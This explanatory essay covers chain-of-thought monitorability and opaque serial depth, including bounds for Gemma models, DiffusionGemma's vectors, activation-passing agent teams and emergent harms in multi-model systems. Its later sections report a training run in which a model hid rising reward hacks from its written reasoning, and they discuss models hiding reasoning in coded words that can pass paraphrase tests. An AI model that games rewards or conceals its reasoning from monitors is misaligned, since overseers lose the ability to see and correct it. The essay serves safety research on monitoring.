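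No driver can save time by switching back, because a narrow road followed by a wide one would now take 85 minutes. Each recommendation is correct for the driver who receives it, so the app would pass any test that checked one trip at a time. The harm comes from thousands of drivers following correct recommendations onto the same roads.

Teams of models can have similar problems because each model changes the conditions under which the others work. Suppose one service writes advertisements, another measures which sell the most, and a third moves money to those. None of them has a plan to manipulate anyone, but together they will keep selecting more manipulative advertisements if those sell better. Drexler recognised this kind of risk in 2019, warning that connected services might develop unintended agent-like behaviour and calling for more research on how to avoid it.

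People can also cause harm by combining models that each passed their safety tests separately. Testing each piece still helps find faults, but developers also have to test the assembled system under realistic conditions. They have to repeat those tests when they replace a piece, because the new one may respond differently to the same messages.

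## Readable text between the steps as a safety property

Amplification and debate need someone to divide a task into steps that a person can check. A language model that writes a chain of thought already divides its work into steps, because each forward pass is a short hidden computation and the text between passes is readable. If each pass is too short for the model to plan anything dangerous, a supervisor who reads the text has a good chance of noticing a dangerous plan.

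### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

A transformer can return a result from its top layer to its bottom layer only by writing it as a token. A chain of computation that isn't written out can therefore go up through the layers only once, however long the text is. Attention doesn't remove this limit, because it always moves information from earlier positions into a higher layer.

If a model can do at most 100 steps in a row in one pass, and a plan needs 100,000, the model has to write intermediate results as text about 1,000 times. The same applies to a team of models that exchange written messages.

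This argument limits only the length of hidden computation. One pass does an enormous amount of work in parallel, so a model can hide a broad calculation more easily than a long one. The argument also assumes that some important tasks can't be reduced to a few sequential steps, even with parallel work. Most experts believe this of P-complete problems, such as planning a series of actions whose results are uncertain.

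### Counting the hidden steps

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) quantified the argument in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest chain of computation a model can do between two readable intermediate steps. To calculate it, they draw the model's whole run as a circuit, mark the readable points (the tokens, in an ordinary language model), and look for the longest path that does not pass through a marked point.

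The definition measures a model's depth by the shallowest circuit that computes the same function, as long as the circuit's size is at most polynomial in the number of parameters. Without that limit, a gigantic table of all possible inputs and outputs would make every model look shallow. Each gate in the circuit either combines two numbers, for example by adding them, or applies a function to one number, so adding n numbers in pairs takes log₂ n steps, rounded up. The definition doesn't count layers, although that would be simpler, because it is unclear what counts as a layer and an attention layer does more steps in a row than a plain multiplication.

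Their worked example is a network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and applies the ReLU, which takes 1 + 1 = 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights, adds them in pairs and applies the ReLU, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 steps.
- The output multiplies four numbers by weights and adds them, which takes 1 + 2 = 3 steps.

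The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9.

The same method gives bounds for Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The table shows the bounds for the longest text each model accepts, along with the results of a program that automates the calculation.

| Model | Layers | Bound by hand | Bound by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
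| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest, but its bound is only 2.6 times as high. Text length matters even less. For the 1B model, doubling it adds eight steps.

### Why a bound is not a measurement

All these figures are upper bounds, because finding the shallowest possible circuit is usually intractable. The toy network's bound of 9, for example, is well above its true depth of 1. It is a ReLU network with one input and one output, and the definition counts any function of a single number as one gate if it consists of smooth pieces.

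Even the exact depth would only be an upper limit on what a model could do. Each step is a single addition or multiplication, and many steps are used to add up long lists of numbers. Large models' failures on three-hop questions without written steps suggest that training may also leave most of the available depth unused. A high bound therefore doesn't show that a model reasons in secret, though a low one is reassuring.

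Comparisons between bounds can also mislead. Brown-Cohen and colleagues ran their program on a mixture of experts with 11 billion active parameters and 91 billion in total. The bound was 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they concluded that mixtures likely have lower opaque serial depth than dense models. A plausible reason is that experts work in parallel, so a developer can add parameters without adding layers. But this mixture has 28 layers and Gemma 3 12B has 48, which accounts for much of the gap. The program also assumed a text of only 512 tokens for the mixture.

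A later use of the program gave the opposite ranking. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) report a bound of 21,235 for Gemma 4 26B A4B, a mixture-of-experts model, and 13,750 for the larger Gemma 4 31B. They explain that the program counts a step that groups tokens by expert and is later undone. This step speeds up the model but contributes nothing to its reasoning.

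### Designs that lengthen the hidden stretch

Some designs let information return to earlier layers, or travel from token to token, without becoming text. The table gives the formulas of Brown-Cohen and colleagues for a model with L layers, vectors of D numbers and a text of T tokens. The example ignores constant factors and uses 50 layers, 4,096 numbers per vector and 100,000 tokens, of which C = 10,000 are reasoning steps.

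| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L(log T + log D) | about 1,450 |
| Recurrence | (L + T) log D | about 1.2 million |
| Continuous hidden thoughts | C·L(log T + log D) | about 14.5 million |
| Unreadable permanent memory | no limit | no limit |

A recurrent network updates a hidden state at every token, so the hidden chain can extend across the whole text. A model with continuous hidden thoughts, such as Meta's experimental COCONUT, feeds its final vector straight back into the first layer after each pass instead of choosing a word. Each thought then adds a full pass to the hidden chain, unless researchers find a way to read the vectors.

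If a model's memory stored unreadable vectors, the model could take vectors from one conversation into the next, build on them and save the result again. Neither the number of layers nor the number of tokens would then limit how much hidden work went into a stored item. A memory made of ordinary text would not increase the depth of hidden work.

### One model, two answers

DiffusionGemma, which Google released in June 2026, shows why the definition of "readable" matters. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and revises the whole canvas up to 48 times, rather than writing from left to right. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the likely tokens, weighted by the probabilities the model assigns them.

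If these vectors are unreadable, the longest hidden chain runs through all 48 revisions. Engels and colleagues calculate a bound of 608,016, which is 28.6 times the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the sister model that writes one token at a time. If the vectors are readable, the chain ends after each revision and the bound is 23,571, or 1.1 times the sister model's. The model usually stops after 12 to 16 revisions, so the larger figure is a worst case.

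To find out which figure is fairer, they removed most of the information from the vectors, keeping only the tokens with a probability of at least 3% and spreading the remaining probability evenly over all the others. Scores on programming, mathematics and science tests stayed the same. In answers to 800 user prompts, over 85% of the tokens they had kept matched or resembled a token that ended up at or near the same position, even in the first revisions. Most of the vectors' useful content was therefore a set of guesses about the final text.

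Some reasoning still disappeared from the final text. In one test, the model had to continue a series in which each number depends on earlier ones, and replace any 3 in the units place with the word "Gold". In a successful run, it first wrote the 3, used it to work out the following numbers and only then replaced it. A supervisor who read only the finished answer would not see the digit that the later numbers depended on.

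DiffusionGemma was about as easy to monitor as its sister model in tests of whether a reader can infer facts about a model's behaviour from its output. But its answers in these tests filled several canvases, which the model writes in order, so the tests provide less evidence about what happens within a single canvas. Engels and colleagues also warn that heavier training or a different design could make the vectors harder to read.

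### Judging readability from the training recipe

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, a November paper from the research organisation Redwood Research, propose a stricter rule for what counts as readable. Their measure, NLS depth, accepts an intermediate step only if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce such output by imitating material that people can understand, such as text, code or images.
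- The developer has not added new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens without a human meaning.
- The developer has not modified the model to use the tokens as a code for some other kind of data.

A developer can check these conditions before training begins, which makes the measure useful for deciding what to build. But ordinary later training never changes the measure's result, even if it turns the chain of thought into gibberish.

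The rule leads to a different conclusion about DiffusionGemma. Sheffield and colleagues class it as a high-depth model because its vectors are not text, and they doubt that methods for reading vectors can fully replace a written chain of thought, especially in larger models. Engels and colleagues rely on evidence that people can read these vectors today. Testing a finished model gives a better picture of it, but a rule based on how a model is made can be applied before anyone has tested it.

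NLS depth also uses more powerful gates, each of which can compute any function of two 32-bit numbers. Gemma's activations have 16 bits, so two fit into one number, and one gate can do several operations at once. This lowers the bound for Gemma 3 1B from 4,490 to

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954,

where 22 layers attend only to nearby text, four attend to all of it, and the last term covers the choice of a token. The model is the same, so the two measures can't share a scale. The paper recommends comparing models by ratios, with both bounds calculated in the same way.

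Across open models, depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of active parameters. If that continues and training computation keeps growing fivefold a year, depth will double only every three to four years, but 1,000 hidden thoughts in a row would multiply depth by 1,000. Some recurrent designs add less depth. Mamba, for instance, updates a hidden state token by token, but a fairly shallow circuit can compute the same result in parallel, so its depth is only moderately higher than a transformer's.

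Looped transformers are harder to classify, since repeating all the layers k times multiplies the depth by k. OpenAI's Astra reportedly uses loops, but Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has said that its computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues think this could still be two or three times the depth of OpenAI's previous best models. They note that Astra's chain of thought is substantially harder to monitor than earlier models', though the cause is unclear.

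The depth measure is known to count steps that don't matter for safety. For example, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open Chinese model, gets about 12,200 steps of depth from a routine that repeatedly rescales 16 numbers. The routine has no learned parameters, so it could not carry out any dangerous reasoning.

### What teams gain by dropping text

Since a written token has room for far less information than an activation vector, researchers have tried letting models exchange activations instead of words.

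In 2025, Vignav Ramesh and Kenneth Li paused one model partway through a forward pass, merged in another model's activations and let the pass continue. They reported results up to 27% better than with written messages, using less than a quarter of the computation. Later that year, Jiaru Zou and colleagues presented LatentMAS, in which the agents in a team reason in continuous vectors and pass on their stored activations. It produced 71% to 84% fewer output tokens than teams that exchanged text and ran about four times as fast, with somewhat higher accuracy.

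These experiments used fairly small open models on standard tests, so they don't show how much frontier models would gain. But they give developers a reason to stop having models in a team communicate in text, and the split that loses the least capability may then be the hardest to supervise. In the extreme case, a single model divided among chips loses almost no capability, but the chips exchange nothing a person could read.

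By Redwood's measure of opaque serial depth, a team that communicates in text is no deeper than a single forward pass, regardless of how many members it has or how long they work. If the members pass activations instead, the chain of hidden computation grows with every handover. A thousand handovers between copies of Gemma 3 1B, with one pass each, would raise the bound on depth from 1,954 to about two million.

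Depth also doesn't measure the total amount of hidden work. A hundred models that exchange activations can do a hundred times as much as one, even if the chain of steps isn't any longer. Sheffield and colleagues therefore suggest also tracking the total computation in any group of models connected without readable text. They expect that connecting deeply recurrent models this way may be easy once developers have built them.

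The trade-off is sometimes smaller. DiffusionGemma kept its scores when its vectors carried only a few likely tokens per position, which means much of their capacity was unnecessary. Developers could run the same test on a team of models by restricting its messages to readable text and measuring how much performance drops. Readable text can still lose its safety benefit if a model also passes vectors along a second route, because the model's reasoning no longer has to go through the text.

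### What the text can leave out

Even when text is the only route between the steps, it may omit what mattered. Training can cause this. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking (getting a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task properly) accidentally affected the model's written reasoning too.

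*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but solutions with the typical features of a hack became 26% more common. A supervisor who read only the reasoning would have thought that hacking was declining. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to about 46.

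In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden from the grading process, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty was the cause. The run was small and did not produce a released model, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. Google gives it as an example of why it does not penalise what models write in their reasoning.

The result is consistent with the argument about depth, because a model must write down a chain of reasoning only if the chain is too long for one pass, and a decision to take a shortcut can be very short. For example, a model that notices a test checks only three cases may need no written steps to exploit this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite experiments in which models that needed a chain of thought to do a task well struggled to hide their behaviour from a monitor.

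A model could also learn to use ordinary words as a secret code. One test is to replace its reasoning with a paraphrase. If the model relied only on the plain meaning, it should do about equally well. According to Sheffield and colleagues, Anthropic found that training a model on paraphrased reasoning worked about as well as training it on the original. But such a test measures average performance, so a model that used a code only on rare, important occasions could still pass.
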